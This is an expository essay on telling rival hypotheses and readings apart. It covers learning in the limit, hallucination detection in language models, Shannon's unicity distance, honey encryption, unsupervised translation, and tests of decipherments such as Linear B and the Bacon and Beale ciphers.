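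An inquirer can sometimes decide between hypotheses in the limit even though no finite evidence could refute either of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an endless supply of swans, in which either all but finitely many are white or all but finitely many are black. A hundred white swans and fifty black ones fit both hypotheses, since either group could be the exceptions. Someone who believed the first hypothesis until the evidence contradicted it could keep believing it while seeing only black swans. A better rule is to switch whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour. The exceptions eventually run out, so the rule settles on the truth. It relies on the assumption that one of the two hypotheses is right. Without that assumption, this is the kind of question on which Belot's opponent could keep an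 open-minded Bayesian from ever settling.

Random samples seldom exclude a hypothesis outright, because even a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. Genin and Kelly therefore define a statistical version of verifiability. A hypothesis is verifiable in this sense if, for any chance of error the inquirer chooses, there is a method that keeps the chance of accepting the hypothesis within that limit when it is false. When the hypothesis is true, the method's chance of accepting it must approach 1 as the sample grows. By this standard an inquirer can refute the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair but can't verify it, because a very slightly biased coin would produce almost the same results.

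The number example would be much easier if each number were drawn at random from the target, with every member equally likely. If the target is L(10) or larger, the chance that a hundred draws contain nothing above 9 is at most (10/11)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 14,000. The learner can make the chance of a false answer arbitrarily small by waiting long enough after each new largest number. But this depends on knowing how the numbers are drawn. If whoever supplies them may withhold 10, seeing a hundred numbers without it puts no limit on the chance of error.

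### The case for being content with convergence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two ornithologists who want to know whether all ravens are black. A bold one says yes after the first black raven and keeps saying so unless a raven of another colour appears. A sceptical one gives no answer until the evidence entails one. The bold ornithologist ends up with the right answer whether or not all ravens are black. The sceptical one does so only if some raven isn't black, and otherwise never answers.

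Learning theorists can agree with the sceptic that the next raven might be white, however many black ones have gone before. They also accept that the bold ornithologist may never know that the question is settled, since, in William James's phrase, "no bell tolls". But they argue that anyone who wants the right answer has to risk being wrong, because proof may never come. For example, a learner who refused to guess L(5) without a certificate would never guess.

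This reasoning can also favour one hypothesis over another without giving it a higher prior. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue, with an unknown date for the switch from green to blue. An inquirer who predicts green until a blue emerald appears will settle on the truth in every case. One who always predicts that the next emerald will be the first blue one will never settle on "green" if all emeralds are green. Speakers of the grue-bleen language would reach the same verdict, whereas in Solomonoff's approach the choice of language can change which hypothesis counts as simpler.

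But the recommendation depends heavily on which possibilities are open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in some versions of the riddle, the same reasoning favours predicting grue.

A more serious objection is that a guarantee about the limit places no restriction on what anyone believes today. Consider a learner that answers L(1,000,000) for the first billion numbers, whatever they are, and then switches to the largest-number rule. It also identifies every L(n) in the limit. After 2, 0, 5, 1, 5, 3 the two learners disagree, and the guarantee of eventual success gives no reason to prefer either answer.

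One can add further requirements, such as changing one's mind as seldom as possible. The stubborn learner may need n + 1 changes to reach L(n), while the largest-number rule never needs more than n. That is a good reason to prefer the largest-number rule, but it concerns the whole inquiry and doesn't make L(5) any more probable after six numbers.

The learner also doesn't know how long it has to wait. Mansouri and colleagues point out that when it converges depends on the target and the order of the data, neither of which it knows in advance. Some agents can at least tell whether they are making progress, an ability called sensing. Convergence also differs from the reliability that externalists have in mind. Ruth's feeling about ambiguous messages is right 95% of the time, and that rate bears on her belief that this particular word was RIVER. A method that is only sure to succeed eventually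 may have no such success rate at any particular stage.

### When the whole sequence settles nothing

Gold's model assumes that every member of the target eventually appears, and convergence can be impossible without this. If some numbers may be left out, a sequence that repeats 0 to 5 for ever could come from L(5), L(6) or any larger language. Even someone who saw the whole infinite sequence couldn't tell which, and a learner that settles on L(5) will be wrong for ever if the target is L(6). *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) makes the same point about any two languages when the learner sees only sentences that belong to both, and concludes that identifying the true language is no longer a meaningful goal in that setting.

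Ties can also be permanent when no data are missing. Li and colleagues study a learner that sees pairs of items and knows only that exactly one item in each pair belongs to the target. Suppose one candidate contains the numbers up to 5 and another contains all the numbers above 5. The pair {2, 9} fits both, and so does every other pair the learner could see, because each candidate contains exactly what the other leaves out. Telling the learner whether any one number belongs to the target would settle the question.

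One response is to aim for something weaker than truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if some white ravens stay hidden forever, "all ravens are black" at least gets the observations right. Van Fraassen's view of science is similar, but he wants theories to be right about everything observable, not just what people happen to observe.

In *A General Theory of (Identification in the) Limit and Convergence*, Lin (2017) instead proposes a new definition of success for cases in which even the complete infinite data may not determine the right answer. The definition uses a form of convergence between *pointwise* convergence, in which the time needed can differ from case to case, and *uniform* convergence, in which one deadline covers every case. Lin proves that a learner can meet either Gold's definition or the new one without meeting the other, and recommends aiming for both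 where possible. Under the new definition, a learner also never needs to find the truth, abandon it and then return to it. The definition doesn't break the tie, however, because two possibilities that produce identical data will always lead a learner to the same guess, which is wrong in at least one of them.

### Detecting a language model's false statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply Gold's model to *hallucinations*, which are fluent but false statements from a language model. The target language, K, is the set of all true statements. The detector is given a countable list of candidates for K and receives the true statements one at a time. It can also check whether any given statement is in G, the set of the language model's possible outputs. After each step it outputs a verdict on whether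 G contains anything false. The detector succeeds if, for every K on the list and every G, its verdict is eventually right and stays right.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists exactly when a learner can identify K in the limit from true statements alone. If a learner can identify K, the detector can check more and more of the outputs against the learner's current guess. Conversely, a learner can use a detector to identify K by treating each candidate language as a language model's output. The learner names the first candidate that contains all the true statements so far and passes the detector. Eventually, the data eliminate every candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector eliminates every candidate that includes a false one.

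The number example shows why detection can fail. Suppose the true statements are either some L(n) or N, and a language model can output every number. The model hallucinates if the truth is L(n) but not if the truth is N. We show the detector 0 repeatedly until it reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do because the truth could be L(0). Then we show it 1 until it reports a hallucination again, then 2, and so on. The sequence contains every number, so the truth is N and the model never hallucinates, but the detector keeps reporting that it does.

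(Karbasi and colleagues offer a different example of an impossible case, in which the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. This seems to be a slip. A learner can identify these sets by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, so by their own theorem a detector exists.)

Detection becomes possible for every countable list if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false. It reports a hallucination as soon as one of those statements is among the model's outputs, and otherwise reports none. If the labels are correct, a report of a hallucination is conclusive, but the next label might overturn a report that there are none. In Genin and Kelly's terms, the claim that the model makes false statements is verifiable, and its denial is only refutable.

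Karbasi and colleagues take these results to explain why human feedback has been so useful in training language models. The results support this only loosely. The positive theorem assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label, and no real set of labels comes close to that. The negative theorem is about the worst case, since it rules out only a detector that is eventually right about the whole output of every possible model. A detector that falls well short of that standard could still catch most false statements.

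Learning theorists have since done more work on the related task of *generation*, in which the learner only has to produce new sentences of the target language, without naming it. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner can eventually do this without error for any countable list of infinite languages, including lists on which identification is impossible. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow the learner to keep making mistakes indefinitely at a limited rate. Even if that rate must fall to zero, generation becomes possible for some uncountable collections on which no learner can be guaranteed to eventually stop making mistakes.

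Mansouri and colleagues ask when a generator can also certify that its output is correct. Suppose the target contains every whole number except one. A learner can identify the target in the limit by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one it hasn't seen. But at any stage, any unseen number might be the missing one, so the learner can't guarantee that a new number is correct. If the learner can also ask whether a particular number belongs to the target, it can check the numbers in order until the answer is no, and then it knows the target for certain.

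Certification without questions requires each language to contain a finite set of sentences such that all the candidates containing that set have infinitely many sentences in common. If the list of candidates is finite, one well-chosen sentence is always enough. But Mansouri and colleagues also prove that a learner can identify some infinite collections in the limit and still be unable to certifiably generate from them, even if it can ask a question at every step.

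## Whether readings are really tied: the mathematics of codes

It is hard to establish whether theories of light or gravity are really tied, because nobody has a complete list of the rivals. It is much easier with ciphers, because an eavesdropper who knows the number of keys and roughly how predictable the language is can estimate how many keys will still fit after a given amount of text. The ciphertext WNAJW is ambiguous mainly because it is so short, but some ciphers stay ambiguous however much text the eavesdropper collects.

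### Shannon's eavesdropper

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon assumes that the eavesdropper has unlimited time and knows which kind of cipher the sender used, how probable each key is, and how often each message occurs in the language. Given some coded text, the eavesdropper uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every message that could have produced it.

Shannon did this by hand for a shift cipher. He took his message from a random point in a book, which fell inside the word "increases", so the message began "creases to". The table shows the probabilities of the right reading and the most probable wrong one as the eavesdropper sees more letters.

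| Letters seen | Right reading | Strongest wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, 2.8% | E, 13.1% |
| 2 | CR, 3.8% | TI, 28.3% |
| 3 | CRE, 11.1% | PER, 43.9% |
| 4 | CREA, 36.7% | PERN, 63.3% |
| 5 | CREAS, 100% | none |

An eavesdropper who stopped after four letters and chose the most probable reading would have been wrong. The fifth letter ruled that reading out, because PERNF hardly ever occurs in English.

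The probabilities depend on priors, which Shannon took from tables of letter frequencies. He admitted that priors for an intercepted message between Martian invaders would mean almost nothing. But he thought that in practical cases only extreme errors in the priors would matter much, because the number of possible messages grows exponentially with length.

### Counting the keys that still fit

Shannon measured uncertainty about the key by its *entropy*, H(K) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each key. If all keys are equally probable, H(K) is log₂ of the number of keys. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed substitute, so it has 26! keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), and H(K) is about 88.4 bits.

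The *redundancy* D of a language measures how far its patterns restrict what people write. In English, for example, U nearly always follows Q, so the U adds almost no information. If all 26 letters were equally probable and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. Stinson reports experiments that put the true figure for English between 1 and 1.5 bits. Using 1.5, the redundancy is 4.7 − 1.5 = 3.2 bits per letter.

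These two numbers are enough to estimate how many spurious keys survive. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, gives a simple version of the argument, which he credits to Hellman:

1. There are 26ⁿ strings of *n* letters, or about 2^(4.7*n*).
2. If English carries 1.5 bits per letter, about 2^(1.5*n*) of these strings are meaningful. The meaningful fraction is therefore 2^(−3.2*n*), or 2^(−*n*D).
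3. Suppose that decoding with a wrong key gives what is in effect a random string. It will be meaningful with probability 2^(−*n*D).
4. There are about 2^H(K) wrong keys, so the expected number that give meaningful text is about 2^(H(K) − *n*D).

This number falls to 1 when *n* = H(K)/D, a length that Shannon called the *unicity distance*. For simple substitution it is 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters. Each additional letter divides the expected number of spurious keys by about nine.

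| Letters of coded text | Expected spurious keys |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 20 | 22 million |
| 25 | 330 |
| 28 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 0.000000000001 |

This fits Shannon's experience. With 30 letters there was nearly always only one solution, and with 20 it was usually easy to find several.

A unique solution may still be impossible to find. A cipher with a 128-bit key has a unicity distance of only 40 letters of English, but nobody can try 2¹²⁸ keys. Pommerening says that modern cryptologists almost never use the unicity distance, since they care mainly about how much work an attack takes. But the unicity distance is the right kind of measure for deciding whether readings are tied, which is the question here.

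### What the estimate gets wrong

The argument assumes that all keys are equally probable, that all meaningful texts of a given length are equally probable, that the number of such texts grows at a steady rate, and that wrong keys give random strings. These assumptions are poor for short texts. For a shift cipher, the formula gives a unicity distance of 4.7/3.2, or 1.5 letters, whereas Pommerening expected about 5. At 1.5 bits per letter, English would have only eight meaningful two-letter fragments, but it has many more.

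The result also depends on the estimate of D. Stinson takes English to be 75% redundant, or about 3.5 bits per letter, which gives a unicity distance of 25. Shannon's figure was about 2.3 bits, which would give 38. He got 27 only after corrections, including one for short messages not using the whole key. The expected number of spurious keys at 20 letters varies far more, from about 240,000 with Stinson's figure to 4 trillion with Shannon's.

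*Revisiting Unicity Distance* (Lin, 2024) identifies a more basic problem, that the formula counts keys rather than messages. An 18-letter message leaves at least eight letters of the alphabet unused. Their substitutes can be swapped in 8! = 40,320 ways without changing the decoded text, so at least 40,320 keys give the same message. A 20-letter message that uses only 12 different letters has 14!, or about 87 billion, such keys. The estimate of 22 million is therefore not a reliable count of keys, let alone of rival readings.

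Lin counted messages directly, assuming an eavesdropper who knows that the message is a passage from one of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A substitution cipher hides the letters but preserves the pattern of repetitions, so EYE and DID could produce the same coded text. A passage is uniquely identifiable if no other passage of that length in the six books has the same pattern. At 18 letters, 99.2% of the 2.8 million distinct passages were uniquely identifiable. The classical formula couldn't have predicted this for any language, because the unicity distance would be 18.8 letters even if D had its largest possible value of 4.7 bits.

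Lin then generated the same number of artificial passages from the frequencies of short letter sequences in English. Uniqueness passed 99% at 18 letters for these as well, and Lin suggests that the result may reflect English in general more than these six novels. But uniqueness also depends on the number of candidates, since a larger set contains more texts that share a pattern. At 1.5 bits per letter, there are about 134 million meaningful 18-letter texts, nearly fifty times as many as in Lin's collection. Eighteen letters are therefore enough for an eavesdropper who has the right six books, but one who knows only that the message is in English probably needs more, as Shannon found.

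### The one-time pad

Gilbert Vernam's cipher, or *one-time pad*, shifts each letter by a separate random amount. These shifts form the key, which the sender uses only once. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts UHTEF. Shifts of 7, 19, 2, 11 and 24 turn NORTH into UHTEF, but shifts of 2, 19, 25, 11 and 24 do the same to SOUTH. For every five-letter string, exactly one key turns it into UHTEF, and all 11,881,376 keys are equally probable. An eavesdropper who tries them all will get every five-letter string once. They could have written out that list before intercepting anything, so a faster computer doesn't help.

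Shannon called this *perfect secrecy*. The coded text is equally probable whatever the message was, so by Bayes' rule each message is exactly as probable after the interception as before it. (The eavesdropper does learn that someone sent a message. Shannon pointed out that the sender can hide even this by sending an encrypted blank when there is nothing to say.)

Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Each key has to turn different messages into different coded texts, or the receiver couldn't decode them, so there are at least as many coded texts as messages. Under perfect secrecy, every message must be able to produce every one of these texts, and it needs a different key for each, so there are at least as many keys as coded texts.

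The formula for spurious keys gives the same result. A one-time pad adds 4.7 bits of key for every letter, while the redundancy of English removes only 3.2, so the number of spurious keys grows with the length of the message. For 20 letters of English, it is about a billion. This growth depends on the key being random. Some senders have used a passage from a book instead, and Shannon reports that codebreakers can usually solve these ciphers uniquely, because the key is then redundant too.

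A short key can also leave permanent ties if the message has no redundancy. Shannon proved that in most ciphers, *n* letters of coded text can reduce the uncertainty about the key by at most *n*D bits on average. If D is zero, they don't reduce it at all. For example, if someone uses simple substitution to encrypt random letters, such as a list of access codes, every key gives an equally plausible list, however long the list is. A sender can move an ordinary message toward zero redundancy by first removing what the reader can fill in. Shannon estimated that leaving out the vowels would make the unicity distance three or four times as long. But a language is hard to compress completely, and an eavesdropper who correctly guesses a word in the message may still break the cipher.

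### Honey encryption

Most people protect their files with a password rather than a pad of random letters. In a study of more than 69 million users, about 1.08% had the same password. Suppose a thief steals a file that contains an encrypted credit card number and tries common passwords on it. With ordinary encryption, the chance that a wrong password gives 16 digits is less than 1 in 2⁷⁴, so the thief can recognise the right password as soon as a card number appears.

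In *Honey Encryption* (2014), Juels and Ristenpart describe a way to make wrong passwords give plausible messages. For a four-digit PIN, it works roughly like this:

1. The designer estimates how often people choose each PIN. In one collection of 3.4 million, 10.713% were 1234.
2. The designer assigns each PIN a share of a large set of numbers, known as *seeds*, in proportion to its popularity. If there are 100,000 seeds, 1234 gets 10,713 of them.
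3. To encrypt 1234, the program picks one of its seeds at random.
4. The program encrypts that seed with the password, using a cipher in which every password decrypts to some seed.
5. To decrypt, the program recovers the seed and looks up the PIN it belongs to.

A wrong password gives an effectively random seed, so the thief will see 1234 about 10.7% of the time and every other PIN about as often as people choose it. The decrypted PINs look like a list of ordinary people's PINs, and nothing in the list shows which one is real.

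A thief can still guess 1234 and often be right. Honey encryption is more useful for messages that are harder to guess than the password. If the most common password has a 1% share, a thief can recover an account number with a probability of about 1% simply by trying that password. Juels and Ristenpart prove that even a thief with unlimited computing power can do hardly any better. (The proof treats one part of the cipher as a perfectly random function.)

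The decoys must pass every check the thief can run. For example, an RSA secret key, which people use to log in to remote computers, contains two large prime numbers. If the program encoded these like any other numbers, a wrong password would almost never give two primes, and the thief could quickly rule that password out. Juels and Ristenpart place the two primes in a list of about 35,000 random numbers. The decoder takes the first two primes from whatever list it recovers, so a wrong password also gives two primes. The encrypted file is then about 4.5 megabytes long, and the method fails if the thief already has the matching public key.

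The main weakness is in the first step, because the designer has to know how often people really send each message. By Bayes' rule, the thief should multiply the odds on each password by the probability that the owner would send the message it reveals, divided by the probability that a random seed would produce that message. If the designer's estimates are perfect, this ratio is always 1 and the thief learns nothing about the password. But if a decrypted email is a thousand times more common among decoys than among the owner's real emails, the odds on its password fall by a factor of a thousand.

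Estimating these probabilities is feasible for PINs but very hard for natural language. Juels and Ristenpart left messages written by people as an open problem. Beunardeau, Ferradi and colleagues argue in *Honey Encryption for Language* (2017) that methods built on simple models of passwords can't be extended to documents such as emails. Panchal adds in *Differential Privacy and Natural Language Processing to Generate Contextually Similar Decoy Messages* (2020) that a random assortment of words won't fool anyone. Language models can now write fluent decoys, but a fluent email about hiking in Peru is still a poor decoy if the thief knows that the owner spent that month in hospital.

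Honey encryption can also deceive the owner. An owner who mistypes the password gets a believable card number and no error message. Juels and Ristenpart suggest adding a checksum to catch typing errors, but the checksum also helps the thief a little, because it rules out some passwords.

### Translation without a dictionary

Learning to translate an unknown language is partly like breaking a cipher, with the rule of translation as the key. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes when someone could find this rule without *parallel text*, meaning examples of the same message in both languages. The paper is motivated by sperm whale communication, and it defines a correct translation as the one that a mermaid fluent in both languages would give. This definition assumes that there is a right answer,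 which Quine would have questioned.

Their method relies on some English texts being much more plausible than others. A language model they used assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The method selects, from a family of possible translators, the one whose translations of the whale recordings are most plausible overall.

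In one of their models, a share α of all texts is nonsense that neither whales nor people would produce, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The reason the method can work is similar to Shannon's argument:

1. Suppose a translator gets a fraction ε of texts wrong, and that a wrong translation is nonsense with probability α. Each new text then exposes the translator with probability αε.
2. The probability that it gets through *m* texts without producing nonsense is about e^(−αε*m*).
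3. If there are N translators in the family, the expected number this bad that survive is at most about N × e^(−αε*m*).
4. This falls below 1 when ε is greater than (ln N)/(α*m*). So any translator that survives is probably wrong on no more than about that fraction of texts.

Here ln N corresponds to the entropy of the key and α to the redundancy. If it takes a million bits to specify a translator and a tenth of all texts are nonsense, getting the error down to 10% would take roughly 70 million texts. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a bound of this form with larger constants, and a nearly matching limit on what any method can achieve.

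More recordings stop helping once the whales have said everything they ever say. If their language has too few different texts, some wrong translators will never produce any nonsense. Richer languages are therefore easier to translate, which is perhaps surprising. Goldwasser and colleagues found the same in a second model, in which each sentence says that one thing is related to another. They illustrate it with three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which:

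- *bwytaodd siarc siarc*
- *bwytaodd eog bennog*
- *bwytaodd siarc eog*

Suppose a reader knows only that sharks eat sharks and salmon, that salmon eat herring, and that herring eat tiny crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* appears in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* appears twice in one sentence, and only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is "shark". Then *eog* is "salmon" and *bennog* is "herring". If the reader had known fewer facts, two animals might have been interchangeable in the pattern, and the reader could not have worked out which word meant which animal, even with more sentences of the same kind.

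These results require a limited family of translators. If a translator may assign each text a meaning independently of the others, the theorem guarantees nothing, just as an eavesdropper learns nothing from a message encrypted with a one-time pad. The family must also include the right translator, and the language model must not rule out true translations merely because whales talk about unfamiliar things. Even then, some errors could survive, such as swapping "left" and "right" throughout, which would make very few texts implausible. Goldwasser and colleagues say that only supervision can resolve such ambiguities. They also raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

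A more basic worry is that a translator might invent fluent English unrelated to the original. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a test that needs only the English output. The translator translates each turn of a conversation separately. A judge compares the translated turns in their original order with a shuffled version and picks the one that makes more sense. If the translator is making everything up, the original order should win only about half the time.

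Paradise and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia articles in ten human languages with little available text, splitting the articles by paragraph. Fifteen language models translated them and GPT-5 judged the results. The translators' average scores had a correlation of 0.96 with scores based on the English versions. For individual articles the correlation was only 0.54. On ten invented languages, designed to be very unlike human ones, the correlation across translators was 0.78. This is good evidence that the test can rank translators, but a high score doesn't show that a translation is right. A translator that swapped "left" and "right" would probably do just as well, and if each turn began with a number, a translator that understood only the numbers could get a perfect score. A perfect translator can also do no better than chance, for example if it is translating cows that only repeat "I'm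 here. Where are you?"

### When redundancy is enough

When a key to a substitution cipher produces meaningful text, that is very weak evidence for the reading at 10 letters but strong evidence at 40. At 40 letters, the estimated chance that any wrong reading is meaningful is less than one in 800 billion. More coded text therefore helps verify a reading even though nobody has confirmed the message, because wrong readings almost always turn the added text into gibberish. Finding a key that works at 40 letters is also strong evidence for the eavesdropper's assumptions that the message was in English and that the sender used this kind of cipher, because 40 random letters would almost never have a key that turns them into English.

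Shannon therefore advised trusting a solution if the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and being highly suspicious if it is about the same length or shorter. *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher* (von zur Gathen, 2022) applies this test to a 340-symbol message that went unsolved for 51 years, until David Oranchak, Jarl Van Eycke and Sam Blake announced a solution in December 2020. The paper puts the cipher's unicity distance between 80 and 152, so the message is more than twice the unicity distance.

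The calculation has to include every key that could have passed, not just the keys of the cipher the solver settled on. Shannon treated uncertainty about the type of cipher as part of the key. If a solver also makes 100 yes-or-no choices, such as which letters to skip and which misspellings to accept, H(K) grows by up to 100 bits, and at 3.2 bits per letter the solver needs up to about 31 more letters. Shannon mentions the ciphers that people have claimed to find in Shakespeare's plays, supposedly left by Francis Bacon. Solvers who invent rules as they go may have made far more than 100 choices, and unless they can say how many, they can't work out how much text they need.

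## Whether readings are really tied: decipherments and their tests

Shannon's eavesdropper knows what kind of cipher the sender used, but people who work on ancient scripts and old cryptograms usually have to find the rules along with the key. Someone who is free to adjust the rules can make almost any text readable. The most convincing decipherments also correctly read material that wasn't used to find them.

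### Linear B and the tripod tablet

Linear B is a script found on clay tablets written in Crete and mainland Greece between about 1450 and 1200 BCE. It has around 90 signs for syllables, along with small pictures of the goods being counted. There was no bilingual text, and nobody knew which language the tablets were in.

In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober noticed groups of words that began alike and ended differently, which suggested grammatical endings. Such patterns can show that two signs share a consonant or a vowel, but not which one. Michael Ventris, an English architect, used them to arrange the signs in a grid, with a consonant for each row and a vowel for each column. He then guessed that some words on the Cretan tablets were the names of towns, such as *ko-no-so* for Knossos and *a-mi-ni-so* for Amnisos. Because of the grid, each guess gave sounds to whole rows and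 columns. Ventris had expected a language related to Etruscan, but the resulting words looked like Greek. He announced this in July 1952.

An obvious objection to Ventris's decipherment was that a determined reader could find Greek words in a lot of random syllables, because Greek has a large vocabulary and his spelling rules were loose. On his account, the scribes left out many consonants and used the same signs for *l* and *r*, and for *k*, *g* and *kh*, so *ka-ko* can be *khalkos* (bronze) or *kakos* (bad).

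Carl Blegen, an American archaeologist, dug up more tablets at Pylos in 1952. The next spring, after cleaning them, he tried Ventris's published values on one that listed vessels, with a picture beside each entry.

| Signs, in Ventris's values | Meaning in Greek | Picture beside them |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | tripods | a three-legged cauldron, and the number 2 |
| *qe-to-ro-we* | four-handled | a vessel with four handles |
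| *ti-ri-o-we-e* | three-handled | a vessel with three handles |
| *a-no-we* | without handles | a vessel with no handles |

Blegen wrote to Ventris that the match between the tablet's words and pictures seemed too good to be true, and asked whether coincidence could be ruled out. It mostly can. Even if someone had already known that the last three words described handles, randomly matching those words to the pictures would have been right only one time in six. Nobody had known that, and Ventris had fixed the sign values before he saw the tablet. Wrong values would have been unlikely to produce any number words, let alone the right ones. The grammar also fits, since the singular *ti-ri-po* appears beside a single tripod.

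Unlike Roxanne's checks on her fuel gauge, this check could easily have failed. It comes close to certifying the values of the signs on that tablet. It didn't support the values of any other signs, and more than a dozen rare signs still have no agreed value.

### The Friedmans' two conditions

William and Elizebeth Friedman, who became two of the best-known American codebreakers, began their careers at a private laboratory in Illinois whose owner hoped to prove that Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays. In *The Shakespearean Ciphers Examined* (1957) they left the authorship question aside and asked whether any of the ciphers people had claimed to find in the plays were really there. They set two conditions for a valid solution:

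1. The message must make sense and be grammatical in its language. It doesn't have to be true.
2. The system and the key must be definite, so that anyone who applies them to the text gets the same message and no other.

Most of the claims fail the second condition. Ignatius Donnelly, an American politician, published a book in 1888 in which he found secret sentences in the plays by counting words from various starting points and then adding to or subtracting from the counts. A clergyman named Nicholson soon used Donnelly's own numbers to extract the message that Shakespeare had written the play.

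Anagrams fail in a similar way. In 1910 Edwin Durning-Lawrence rearranged *honorificabilitudinitatibus*, a word in *Love's Labour's Lost*, into *Hi ludi F. Baconis nati tuiti orbi*, "these plays, born of F. Bacon, are preserved for the world". His anagram uses every letter exactly once, but so does *Ubi Italicus, ibi Danti honor fit*, "where there is an Italian, honour is paid to Dante".

We can estimate how surprising this is. The 27 letters have about 10²² orders, so choosing an order is like choosing a 73-bit key. Rearranging letters doesn't change their frequencies, so only the language's remaining redundancy can expose a wrong order. For English that is about 2.7 bits per letter, or 73 bits for 27 letters. If Latin is similar, we should expect roughly one spurious solution, even without letting the solver shorten a first name to an initial.

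### When the choices grow with the text

The Friedmans' most interesting case is a cipher that Bacon really did invent and whose rules were definite in principle. It hides a message in the *shapes* of printed letters. The printer uses two slightly different typefaces, *a* and *b*, and each group of five printed letters spells one letter of the message: *aaaaa* is A, *aaaab* is B, and so on. Elizabeth Wells Gallup, whom the Friedmans had worked for in Illinois, sorted the italic letters in early editions of Shakespeare into two typefaces and read out a long secret history of Bacon's life.

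The type was worn and mixed, and the ink had spread. The Friedmans thought Elizabeth Wells Gallup was sincere, but they found that other people couldn't sort the letters as she did. A solver who has to judge by eye which typeface a letter belongs to, and has some idea of the next word, can turn five doubtful letters into any letter of the alphabet.

Since a solver's free choices count as extra key, one made once for the whole message, such as which language to try, costs only a few letters of text. A choice that comes up again at every letter is much worse. Suppose that someone is solving a simple substitution cipher, with its key of 88.4 bits, and may also pick among several options for each letter of the message. At 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, the amount of text needed to test the solution rises like this:

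| Options at each letter | Bits of extra key per letter | Letters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 40 |
| 4 | 2 | 74 |
| 8 | 3 | 442 |
| 10 | 3.3 | no amount is enough |

With ten options per letter of the message, each new letter adds more possible readings than it rules out, so a longer message only brings more spurious readings. These figures are rough because they assume that all the options are equally available and that wrong ones give random letters. Gallup's method allows up to 32 options per letter of the message if every printed letter is doubtful. If only one printed letter in five had been doubtful, she would have had about two options, and her very long message would have been good evidence. The dispute therefore depended on how well anyone could tell the typefaces apart.

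A solver can also gain freedom by ignoring most of the text. Láng, in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, gives the example of the word GENERALIZATION, in which every third letter spells NAZI. The journalist Michael Drosnin searched the Hebrew Bible for words spelled by letters at equal intervals and claimed that they predicted the murder of Yitzhak Rabin. He said he would take his critics seriously if they found assassinations in *Moby Dick*. The mathematician Brendan McKay and his colleagues found those of Indira Gandhi, Abraham Lincoln and John F. Kennedy, among others. Láng contrasts this with an ordinary transposition cipher, which rearranges the letters of a message, so that a solution has to account for every letter.

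Some solutions fall between these extremes because they have a proper key but too little text. In a *homophonic* cipher, several symbols can stand for the same letter. Before the accepted solution of the Zodiac killer's 340-symbol message, a well-known historian of cryptography proposed a solution to its first half. Láng reports that this reading used nearly 100 symbols for around 170 characters, so symbols rarely repeated. If each of 100 symbols can stand for any letter, the key is about 470 bits long and takes about 147 letters to test. A text of around 170 characters therefore leaves very little room for odd spellings, and experts did not accept the solution.

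### Book ciphers and invented languages

Láng sorts ciphers by how easily other people can confirm a solution. For a simple substitution cipher, anyone can test the proposed key on part of the text the solver didn't use. In a book cipher, the numbers point to words or letters in an agreed book, and finding the book is most of the work.

The Beale ciphers, first published in the 1880s, are three lists of numbers that supposedly lead to a treasure in Virginia. James Ward is said to have solved the second list by taking the first letters of numbered words in the Declaration of Independence. Nobody has solved the others. Applying the Declaration to the first list produces nonsense, except that at one point the letters run through the alphabet from A to P. Some people think a hoaxer got bored there, while others think the sequence hints that the writer encrypted the message twice.

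Beale supposedly encoded the solved list, the second message, in the 1820s and made many mistakes in counting the words. When cryptologists repeated Ward's procedure with an ordinary copy of the Declaration, they got a much less clear text than the one he published. Ward had apparently used the same version as Beale and made the same counting errors, without mentioning any difficulty. Láng suggests that Ward may have written the cipher himself. The story of the message's origin is therefore very doubtful, even though its wording is hardly in doubt.

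Invented languages are harder still, because each symbol can stand for a whole word. The Rohonc Codex is an illustrated manuscript in an unknown script. Láng points out that anybody could assign nouns to its symbols and produce a prayer, a list of demons or a string of obscenities. Gábor Tokai and Levente Király instead began with the pictures, which show biblical scenes, and with repeated patterns at chapter openings, which they took to be the names of the four evangelists. Their dictionary then produced readable text elsewhere in the book, including the Lord's Prayer and a passage from Matthew about good and bad fruit.

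Láng accepts Tokai and Király's solution, and the long passages are impressive, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Láng counts matches between numbers in the codex and the Gospels, such as five loaves and two fish, as confirmation. But Tokai and Király used the Gospel stories to identify the digits, so only the matches they hadn't already used can test the solution. The dictionary is also loose in places, with one group of symbols meaning "we", "man" or "you".

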